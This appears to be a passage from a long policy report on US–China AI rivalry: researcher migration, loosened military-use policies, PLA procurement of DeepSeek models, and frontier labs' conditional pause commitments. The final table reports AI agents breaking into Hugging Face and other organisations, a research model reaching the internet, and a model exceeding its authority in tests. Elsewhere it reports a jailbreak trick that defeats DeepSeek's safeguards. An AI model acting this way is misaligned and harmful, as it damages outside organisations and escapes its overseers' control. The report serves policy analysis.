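*The Economist* came closer to measuring returns. It found that 12 per cent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China in 2019, and 28 per cent in 2025, according to The Business Times' *归国者* (2026). Most still stayed abroad. The increase is consistent with the 87 who stayed, because people who settled in America before 2019 had less reason to leave than students who graduated later and found good jobs in China.

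Some of those who returned were very senior. Wu Yonghui, who had worked at Google for 17 years and helped develop Gemini, joined ByteDance in February 2025 to lead basic research in its AI division. Zhou Hao moved from Google DeepMind to Alibaba in early 2026. In July Tian Yonglong, who had worked at both Google and OpenAI, joined Tencent. *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’*, by the Korean journalist 이, lists these moves along with a count by the *Financial Times*. Three specialist headhunters told the *Financial Times* in April 2026 that they had helped more than 30 researchers move from the United States to China in a year, up from fewer than ten the year before.

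The headhunters counted only their own clients, so the total must be higher. Even three times their count would be a small part of the American workforce, but one person with the right experience can save a competitor months of failed training runs.

Higher pay no longer keeps many of these people in America. A headhunter in Beijing told Mint, in *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* (2026), that some of his clients let him match or exceed Silicon Valley salaries. When Meta announced layoffs in April, he booked a trip to its home town. The Business Times reported that a postdoctoral researcher in Singapore had told *Lianhe Zaobao*, a Chinese-language newspaper there, that large Chinese companies were offering 2 to 3 million yuan a year, roughly $300,000 to $440,000, for technical management jobs. Meta offered far larger packages in 2025, but few researchers in America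 ever get such packages. Lower taxes and living costs can make a Chinese offer worth more than the same salary in San Francisco, according to VietNamNet's *Lý do các nhà khoa học AI hàng đầu ồ ạt rời* (2026), a summary of the *Financial Times* report.

Pay is only one reason researchers choose Chinese laboratories. ByteDance and Tencent gave their senior recruits whole research organisations to run. Roboticists want to be near Shenzhen's factories, where they can get parts and repairs quickly. Others mention their parents, their children's schools or the difficulty of getting a green card. Kelvin Sun, who runs a company that tracks AI talent, said in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that top researchers care most about pay, computing power and research freedom. The United States still has the advantage in computing power.

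Chinese companies also lose people. Meta has hired AI engineers from Alibaba. Pang Tianyu, whom Tencent had recruited from a laboratory in Singapore, left after less than nine months, according to VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* (2026).

### Visas and exit bans

Both governments have made it harder for researchers to move between the two countries. In 2020, President Trump suspended entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. Metz and Tan reported in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) that many other Chinese researchers struggle to get visas, and that some avoid travelling because they fear American officials won't let them back in.

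Companies bring in many foreign engineers on the H-1B, a visa for skilled workers. Meta alone received about 6,300 approvals in 2025. That September Trump imposed a charge of $100,000 on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, initially for a year. The charge is a minor expense for a developer that pays a researcher several million dollars, but it might lead a university or a young start-up to hire someone else.

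The larger effect may be on students who never apply to American universities. A careers adviser at Tsinghua University told the *Financial Times* that about 20 per cent of its engineering graduates now apply for American doctorates, down from about half before the pandemic. Ma and Yang think both American visa restrictions and better jobs at home explain why more Chinese researchers stay in China, but they cannot separate the two effects with their data.

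China also tries to keep its experts at home. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that since early 2025 the authorities had advised leading AI specialists not to visit the United States. New rules let officials stop citizens from leaving for months or years if they break export controls and threaten the country's technological security, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026).

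The best-known case is Manus, an AI start-up that moved from China to Singapore in July 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese officials investigated the sale and reportedly barred the chief executive and the chief scientist from leaving China. The officials believed Manus had harmed the national interest by taking 40 core technical staff and their data abroad. In March 2026 they warned MiroMind, another company that had been moving technical staff overseas.

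These controls mainly protect Chinese companies from American recruiters, but they could also make it harder for those companies to recruit. A researcher in California who is considering a job at ByteDance has to ask whether China would let them leave in three years, and whether the United States would let them back in.

### Yao Shunyu's objection to Anthropic

Yao Shunyu, a theoretical physicist, publicly left Anthropic over its position on China. He had joined in October 2024 and worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and he left in September 2025 for Google DeepMind, where he works on Gemini. A computer scientist also named Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Both studied at Tsinghua, and readers who confuse them may conclude that Anthropic's position drove a leading researcher to a Chinese rival. Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026) warns that they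 are different people.

Anthropic had long kept Claude out of China, but Chinese-owned companies could still reach it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In early September 2025, it stopped serving any company more than half owned by owners from China or another country where it does not offer its products. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services. This use restriction was unusual because it depended on who owned the customer, regardless of what the customer wanted to do.

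In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) gave Anthropic's "anti-china statements" as one of his two main reasons for leaving the company. He attributed about 40 per cent of the decision to them, and cited in particular a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He thought most of his colleagues would disagree with such language, but he didn't see how he could stay. He still recommended Anthropic as one of the best places for physicists to begin in AI.

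By his own estimate, then, other things mattered more. He also objected to Anthropic's statements about China, which are distinct from its sales policy. The company could have kept the ownership rule and described it as a matter of legal risk, without calling China an adversary. This would not have weakened security, and he might have stayed.

His case still shows that a voluntary limit can repel staff as well as attract them. Losing staff this way lowers G, the gain from refusing in the contract inequality. Some researchers who admire Anthropic for refusing to help with mass surveillance may also dislike its views on China.

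Anthropic's restrictions may also have influenced where people in China work. The Business Times reports that a source close to Manus told *Lianhe Zaobao* the start-up moved to Singapore partly because it relied on Claude and Anthropic had stopped serving users in China. Manus moved in July, two months before the ownership rule, so the source must have meant the older ban. If the account is right, that ban helped push a team of Chinese engineers out of China, at least until Beijing intervened.

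### Whether the fear changes companies' promises

No researcher appears to have said publicly that they left an American company for a Chinese one because of a safety rule or a limit on military work. Those who returned to China mention pay, authority, family, factories and visas. Yao had a political objection to his employer and went to another American company. *Why I left Google DeepMind* gives the opposite reason for resigning, that Google had accepted military terms its author considered too loose.

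Someone may have left for China because they found Anthropic too cautious and not said so. But a researcher with that complaint has little need to go to China. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are all nearby, and joining one of them requires neither a new visa interview in Beijing nor working in a second language. Limits on military use are an especially unlikely reason for Chinese citizens to leave, since few of them can work on classified American systems anyway and some may welcome the limits.

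A company that promised to pause training might lose ambitious researchers, who want to build the strongest models. If only one American developer paused, they would probably join a domestic rival. If all American developers paused together, the best place to continue would be a Chinese company, which researchers educated in China could join more easily than most. *The Economist* found that 15 per cent of GPT-5's contributors had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Losing many of them would hurt American developers, but some would wait for the pause to end, since moving to China might be hard to reverse.

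So far, companies have behaved as if the danger of losing researchers to China were small. Anthropic kept its ownership rule after Yao left, and in February 2026 Amodei still opened his refusal of the Pentagon's terms by writing about defeating autocratic adversaries. That month, the company also dropped its promise to pause. It worried about falling behind competitors, but did not say that it feared its researchers would move to China.

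The fear has much more influence on arguments about immigration and security, where people use it to support opposite policies. Ma cited his figures in the *Washington Post* to call for the repeal of the 2020 entry ban, arguing that America's rapid progress in frontier AI relies largely on top researchers from China. Others in Silicon Valley worry that Chinese staff could steal secrets, which is a reason to hire fewer of them or watch them more closely. Sheehan thinks the benefits of hiring them far outweigh the risk of espionage. The evidence of the 87 who stayed favors his argument for people already established in the United States. His argument is harder to judge for new arrivals, who have had less time to settle and now have better offers in China.

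## Whether rivalry with China explains loosened limits

Four American developers loosened their limits on military use before Hegseth demanded "all lawful uses". OpenAI changed its policy in January 2024, Anthropic in June, Meta in November, and Google in February 2025. No Chinese company was bidding for the same contracts, but fear of China could still have influenced the four companies, as could the Pentagon's budget or a wish to please a new president.

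### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024

Until 10 January 2024 OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version still told customers not to "develop or use weapons", but it no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept revealed in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

An OpenAI spokesman gave two reasons, neither related to China. The company wanted principles that ordinary users could remember, and it wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a statement quoted by Verdict, OpenAI said it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed such projects.

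The change went further than those reasons required. An exception for defensive cybersecurity would have covered the work with DARPA. OpenAI instead deleted the whole ban, which also allowed logistics, planning and intelligence analysis. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that it would be "disingenuous" to help run a military's command systems while claiming to have no part in its weapons.

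OpenAI also had a commercial interest in dropping its military ban. Its largest investor, Microsoft, was a major defence contractor and resold OpenAI's software. OpenAI did publicly raise competition with China later, in December 2024, eleven months after dropping the ban. That month it agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones, and the announcement included a warning that the United States might lose its technological edge to China.

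Anthropic announced its own exceptions in June 2024. Selected government agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, for instance to find human traffickers or get early warning of an attack. Anthropic kept its bans on weapons design, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. It said it was adapting its terms to the needs of public servants and did not mention China. In the same post, it advertised Claude's arrival on the Amazon cloud services that American intelligence agencies use.

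Amodei may have had China in mind anyway. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay he published that October, he wanted democracies to use AI to gain a military advantage over autocracies. Anthropic's public pages also didn't list everything it allowed. In March 2026, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* still gave foreign intelligence analysis as its only example, although by then the military's own terms permitted offensive cyber operations.

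### Meta and Google

Meta changed its policy three days after an embarrassing news report. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported on 1 November that six Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on one of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Some of the researchers worked for the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Llama's licence forbade military use, and Meta called the PLA's use unauthorised, but Meta could not take the model back.

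ChatBIT may have had little military value. The researchers adapted it with only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Pomfret and Pang could not confirm its capabilities, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

On 4 November Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave rivalry with China as a reason more openly than OpenAI or Anthropic had. He wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that China was racing to develop its own open models and that American ones should become the world's standard.

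The ChatBIT episode gave Meta a good argument for the exemption. A company like Lockheed Martin would not risk breaking Llama's licence, whereas a Chinese military researcher could ignore it. Meta's ban therefore restrained the American military more than the Chinese one. Meta could also have responded by publishing its next model less freely, which would have kept that model from both militaries.

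Meta must have decided to work with the military before the news from China came out, although Gizmodo presented the announcement as a response to that news. Clegg named 14 partner companies, and some had already started work. Scale AI was adapting Llama to plan operations and find adversaries' weaknesses, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code. Meta can hardly have arranged all this in three days. The report from China probably influenced when Meta made the announcement and how much it said about China.

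Meta benefits when other companies build on its models, although it gives Llama away and so was not seeking licence fees. It also needed political support in Washington after Llama had been used in Chinese military research.

Google made the last of the four changes on 4 February 2025, when it deleted its list of "Applications we will not pursue". According to Jewish World Review, the list had ruled out weapons, some kinds of surveillance, technology likely to cause overall harm, and uses that break international law or human rights principles. Google's *Responsible AI* replaced these bans with a promise to weigh each project and go ahead only if its benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks. The company still promised to respect international law and human rights, but it could now decide to build a weapon if it judged the benefits great enough, which the old list had not allowed.

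Google explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and standards bodies had since written their own principles. It also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said democracies should lead. It did not name China, but most readers would have assumed China was the main competitor, since DeepSeek's R1 model had caused American technology shares to fall a week earlier.

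Fortune (2025) instead noted that Pichai had attended Trump's inauguration two weeks before the change. Google was already one of four companies selling cloud computing to the Pentagon under a contract worth up to $9 billion, and it won its AI award five months after the change.

### Rivalry as a reason and as a justification

Of the four companies, only Meta and Google cited international competition when they loosened their limits, and they were the last to do so. If fear of China had been the main cause, OpenAI's explanation should have mentioned it too. Google's history is also evidence against this cause, because the company promised in June 2018 not to build AI weapons even though the Pentagon's defence strategy had already treated China as a leading rival that January.

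Between 2018 and 2025 the models became much more useful to militaries, and the contracts grew. By February 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had loosened their public limits and were working with defence customers, while Google had not yet loosened its own. Ordinary competition among American suppliers fits this order of events better than rivalry with China does.

Rivalry with China and the pursuit of Pentagon contracts are hard to separate completely, because the Pentagon wants AI partly to keep ahead of China. A company that wants the Pentagon's money is responding to the rivalry even if its managers never think about China. But the rivalry doesn't explain why a company would give up a particular limit. A supplier that believed American forces needed better intelligence analysis could sell them that and still refuse to build weapons, as Anthropic did in June 2024.

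### How the People's Liberation Army buys AI

China's government has spent years trying to get civilian companies to supply its armed forces, a policy it calls military-civil fusion. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its requests on a procurement website, companies bid, and an award notice names the winner. A small public contract can be worth having because it may lead to work the PLA never advertises.

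*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covers 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. It defines AI broadly, so the notices include drones and simulators as well as language models. The prices listed in 2,090 of the notices total $535.5 million.

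State-owned defence companies still got most of the money. Among the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, they received $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for companies that reported no state ownership. The companies reporting no state ownership made up nearly three quarters of the 338 and won the most contracts, 764, but their contracts averaged about $170,000, less than a quarter of the state-owned companies' average.

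The most successful of them was iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, including one for a system to process and translate speech. It has close ties to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. Others made drones or analysed satellite images. Universities also took part. Tsinghua, where Zhipu began, won seven contracts.

A Chinese company that doesn't report state ownership may still have official backing. Sichuan Tengden, one such company that supplies combat drones, had received large investments from provincial governments. The notices also leave out classified purchases, which probably include the most important ones. McFaul and colleagues therefore show that civilian companies supply military AI in China, but not how much.

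### DeepSeek in military tenders

Their data end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1. Within weeks, Chinese military units were trying DeepSeek's models in non-combat roles, according to FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025).

Requests for more aggressive uses followed. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice in which a unit in Anhui province sought a cyber training system that would work with DeepSeek and perform "intelligent attack". Other documents contained requests for DeepSeek models to help control groups of unmanned vehicles or support "psychological attack". In August 2025 one unit wanted a system that could translate, analyse flight paths and compare images, which is much closer to the work Claude did for the Pentagon.

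Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters separately found a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. These are small numbers for a website that posts around 25,000 notices a day. A tender also records what a unit wants, and the unit may never receive a working system.

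Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek's models are. Some at the National University of Defense Technology praise them for running on modest Chinese chips. Others complain that R1 is too large for small drones and that the more compact V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Their doubts about reliability resemble Amodei's objection to using current models in fully autonomous weapons. Several also want humans to keep authority over the systems.

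### A sale and a download

DeepSeek may not have sold anything in most of these cases. Its models are open-weight, so a military laboratory can download one itself, or another company can download one, adapt it, install it on a military server and charge for the work. Cheung and Lau found that private companies of this kind had won most of the contracts. One of the largest contracts went to 100 Trust, a firm in Shanxi province that sells computers with Huawei chips.

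Some developers do sell directly to the military. DataExa launched a language model for military users in 2023, with functions such as planning combat missions and allocating forces, according to chinatechnosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*. DataExa could refuse an order, but DeepSeek doesn't receive one when 100 Trust installs one of its models, and Meta likewise had no chance to turn down the makers of ChatBIT.

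In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services in ways that went beyond making its models available. The official did not publish the evidence, and DeepSeek did not reply to Reuters. Tenders that name DeepSeek's models don't show whether the accusation is true, because they would look the same whether or not the company had helped.

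The PLA's use of a company's models does not show that the company supplies the PLA, and this applies to American companies too. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that Chinese military intelligence very likely used models from Meta and OpenAI, as well as from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba.

### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set of AI safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about how their models work, and study the risks of advanced AI. Western companies had made similar promises. But the Chinese text, unlike the commitments from the Seoul summit, does not require companies to halt development if the danger reaches a certain level. It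 also does not limit military use.

More detailed documents followed in 2025. In July the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published a framework with "red lines" that models should not cross, covering dangers such as biological weapons and loss of human control. In September a Chinese standards committee issued a new version of the national governance framework that covers some of the same dangers. Both documents set out what developers should do, but they are not promises by DeepSeek or Alibaba. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in 2025, and none was Chinese.

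Chinese developers once restricted military use in their licences. DeepSeek's model licence of October 2023 prohibited use of its models "for military use in any way", and required anyone who distributed an adapted version to include the same ban. The licence for Zhipu's early ChatGLM model also barred military use, as did Tencent's licence for the Hunyuan models it released in 2024.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence does not limit how the work is used, so the military ban does not apply to R1. The original V3, released a month earlier, carried the old restrictions, but DeepSeek released an updated V3 under the MIT licence in March 2025. A military contractor could avoid the ban by choosing the newer version. Zhipu also switched to the MIT licence with GLM-4.5 in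 July 2025.

DeepSeek said developers had found its earlier, non-standard licence harder to understand. That is believable, because businesses prefer licences their lawyers already know. DeepSeek was also competing with Alibaba, which offered many of its Qwen models under a similarly permissive licence. There is no public evidence that the army asked for the change. Ordinary competition for programmers could have led DeepSeek to drop the ban on military use without thinking much about the military.

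DeepSeek's ban on military use, which it dropped in January 2025, probably wouldn't have stopped the PLA. McFaul and Bresnick report that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen restricted Nvidia chips to do research with "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model. DeepSeek's best-known model of that size is a version of Llama trained on R1's answers, and Meta's licence, which bans military use, still covers it. If the laboratory meant that model, it planned to ignore an American company's ban.

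### Whether a Chinese company can refuse

Chinese law gives companies little support against their government. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation allows the state to requisition civilian property in an emergency. The state also holds small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba.

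The American government has coercive powers too, and Hegseth threatened to use one of them. But Anthropic could publish its refusal, sue the government and win one of its two cases. A Chinese developer that called its army's plans incompatible with democratic values could not expect a sympathetic judge or much press coverage. No leading Chinese developer is publicly known to have refused a military request, though one may have refused privately, and both sides would have reasons to keep that quiet.

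Chinese companies can still make general promises. In October 2022 Unitree, which makes robot dogs, joined Boston Dynamics and four other companies in pledging not to weaponise their general-purpose robots, and Beijing apparently tolerated the pledge. Two years later Chinese soldiers appeared on state television with a rifle mounted on a robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's. The company said it did not sell to the military. McFaul and Bresnick have since found procurement documents in which the military requested Unitree's robots, so the pledge did not stop it from seeking them.

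Dependence on foreign suppliers and customers gives Chinese companies a different reason for caution. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, alleging that it had helped modernise China's military, which Zhipu disputed. A developer that wants to buy American chips or sell to European businesses may therefore lose more from a military contract than it earns. Anthropic faced the opposite pressure when its own government punished it for refusing.

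Competition within China makes other kinds of restraint risky for its developers. They have cut prices sharply and given away strong models, so a company that delays a release for testing may lose customers to a rival's model. The December 2024 promise set no standard for how well a model had to perform in tests. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre reported that one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The US government wants customers to choose American AI, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason.

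Rules that bind every competitor hold up better than voluntary limits. Chatbots offered to the Chinese public must meet the government's content rules, so no company gains an advantage by ignoring them. But the rules on generative AI do not cover systems that organisations use without offering them to the public, which would leave out most military work.

### How far ahead the United States is

In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. People often quote such estimates as the American lead because many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

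Estimates of this kind usually measure how long one group of models takes to match another group's test scores. They are little help in judging how many copies of a model a country can run, which depends on its chip supply, and they cannot include models that companies keep secret.

A lead in the laboratory is a poor guide to military strength. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude with existing American models. A military that takes that long to install a new model can lose the benefit of a four-month lead to an opponent that installs an older model faster.

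People who accept the estimate of a four-month US lead draw opposite conclusions from it. Those who want to speed up argue that a six-month pause would turn the lead into a two-month deficit. Those who want restraint reply that racing gives the US only four months before China has the same dangerous ability, so the time is better used for safeguards or the talks between the two governments. The first group is right if a few months' lead could decide which country permanently dominates AI, but the lead is worth much less if China would catch up anyway.

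The first argument also assumes that Chinese developers would keep advancing at the same speed while American ones paused. McFaul and Bresnick write that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories reportedly trained their models partly on the outputs of American models. If half of China's progress came from copying, Chinese developers would make only three months of progress during a six-month American pause and would still be a month behind. But they could keep copying models that were already public, so they might not slow down until late in the pause.

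Some kinds of voluntary restraint protect the American lead over China. ChatBIT's makers could use Llama because Meta had published it, and Meta could have denied them the model by withholding it. Anthropic refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies, though no law required this, to keep American technology from a rival.

### A ban on two uses

Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons did not require it to train smaller models or release them later. OpenAI led the industry when it released ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, and its policy still banned all military use at the time. That ban was far broader than the two limits Hegseth objected to.

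A ban on certain uses could slow a developer indirectly by reducing its income or user feedback. Anthropic had no feedback from the military to lose, because it could not see what the military typed. The danger to its income came mainly from the government's penalties, so an administration worried about losing to China could have avoided most of that danger by changing suppliers without the designation.

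The rivalry matters more to the use of autonomous weapons than to the development of AI, since an army whose weapons must wait for human approval may lose a battle even if it has the better model. The Pentagon could still buy such weapons from another supplier, as Amodei accepted. The ban on mass surveillance of Americans creates no comparable disadvantage, because watching Americans does not help the United States build better models.

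## Whether a promise to slow down survives competition

A company that pauses training loses ground to every rival that keeps working, unlike one that only restricts how customers use its models. OpenAI rewrote its development commitments in April 2025 to account for less careful rivals, and Anthropic did the same in February 2026. Yet both stopped some of their work later that year.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

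Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated the danger each model posed with its safeguards in place. Regardless of what competitors did, the company could release only models rated medium or lower and continue developing only those rated high or lower.

The next version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), bases the requirements on what a model can do. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. OpenAI also added an exception under which it "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

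OpenAI attached four conditions to this adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because outsiders would learn from it that something had changed. The others depend on OpenAI's own judgment, and the one about overall risk may be easy to meet. If a rival's model already gave anyone instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, OpenAI could argue that removing its own filter would add almost no danger, since a terrorist would use the rival's model instead. A third company could then point to both models and make the same argument.

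Critics objected to the exception when OpenAI published it, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI is not publicly known to have used the exception, which cannot release the company from legal duties. In 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on its obligations under Californian and European AI rules, and said the Preparedness Framework would remain the basis for practices that go beyond what those rules require.

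### Anthropic's wording before and after

The safety levels in Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A revision in October 2024 kept the commitment, but Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

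Anthropic loosened some smaller promises in 2025. In March it dropped its promise to define each safety level before building a model that needed the level below, because it now considered the promise an unnecessary complication. In May, the month it began using its level 3 safeguards, it decided that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It gave technical reasons for both changes and did not mention competition.

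The rewrite of 24 February 2026 went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company had updated four more times by July, separates the company's own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Under those recommendations, for example, a developer with a very capable model should make a strong argument that neither its users nor anyone who stole it could use it to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

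The company still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has built a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong safety argument, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- **Everyone else is careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

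Suppose Anthropic is six weeks ahead of two rivals, and one of them publishes nothing about its safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead and can't show that all its competitors are careful, so neither of its promises to delay applies. This situation is close to normal for the industry. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Uncertainty also favours going ahead, because Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, and they keep much of that evidence secret.

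The policy includes some checks on this freedom. If Anthropic justifies a decision partly by the risks that other developers create anyway, it must explain in a published risk report how its precautions compare with theirs. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must both approve the report. In April Anthropic also clarified that it might pause in other situations. By July the policy said the company "would strongly consider" doing so, which is weaker than a promise.

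### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic described the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow AI development without help from regulators.

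Formal models give this argument only partial support. In a 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that becomes slightly more careful can make disaster more likely by losing to a reckless rival. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint still achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up its promise because of a forecast. It could have kept the promise until a rival actually went ahead without safeguards, which is roughly how OpenAI's exception works.

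In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it needed to break the old promise. But he argued that people had relied on that promise, and that breaking it would make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other later. Anthropic had always said that it might revise the policy. Even so, a company that drops a promise when keeping it looks like a disadvantage gives its rivals little reason to make promises.

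Anthropic published the new policy on the same day that Amodei met Hegseth. There is no public evidence that one caused the other. Such a thorough rewrite must have begun well before the meeting. It also did not give Hegseth what he wanted, because the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were in the military's usage terms and stayed there.

### What a conditional commitment needs

A conditional commitment could in theory solve the problem Anthropic described. A company that pauses only while its rivals do the same will not fall behind them. For this to work, the companies need a trigger that all of them can see, so that they agree on when the pause begins. They also need a way to verify that the others have stopped. And each must expect the response to cheating to outweigh what it would gain by cheating.

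Suppose two companies agree to stop training for three months, and one secretly continues. If the other finds out after two weeks, it can resume training having lost only two weeks, but if it finds out at the end, it has lost three months, which may have been its whole lead. Slow detection can therefore make the promise worthless even if both companies would prefer to pause, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

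The trigger for OpenAI's exception is partly visible, since everyone can see a rival's release but few outsiders can compare the safeguards behind it. Lowering its own safeguards would be an odd response, because the public would bear most of the added risk while the careless rival would lose little.

Anthropic's trigger is harder to observe. A model counts as "highly capable" if AI could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research roughly doubles the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, if better chips and algorithms together normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81, the usual gain over two years. In July the company revised this definition and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

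On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, but a rival could hardly have worked out from public information when the threshold was reached.

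The best outside evidence came from METR, an American testing organisation. Anthropic gave it internal data and let it interview staff over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. On benchmarks, Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

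Anthropic removed so many details from METR's report that others will find it hard to check. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged this but said that publishing the causes of the speedup could give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His concern is reasonable, and it would apply to most attempts to verify a pause, because an inspector may need to see the information that a company least wants its rivals to have.

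### Five pauses in 2026

While these promises were becoming more conditional, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work without waiting for the other.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Some training of its latest models; its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | xAI released Grok 4.6 |
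| Anthropic, summer | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Outside cybersecurity tests; riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | OpenAI was also pausing some training |
| OpenAI, September | A research model had reached the internet | Training of its most capable models, and their use with tools | 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had exceeded its authority in internal tests | A public release planned for October | Open-ended | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
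| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Initial training of its next generation of models | At least six weeks | Google DeepMind reported a leap in Gemini's abilities |

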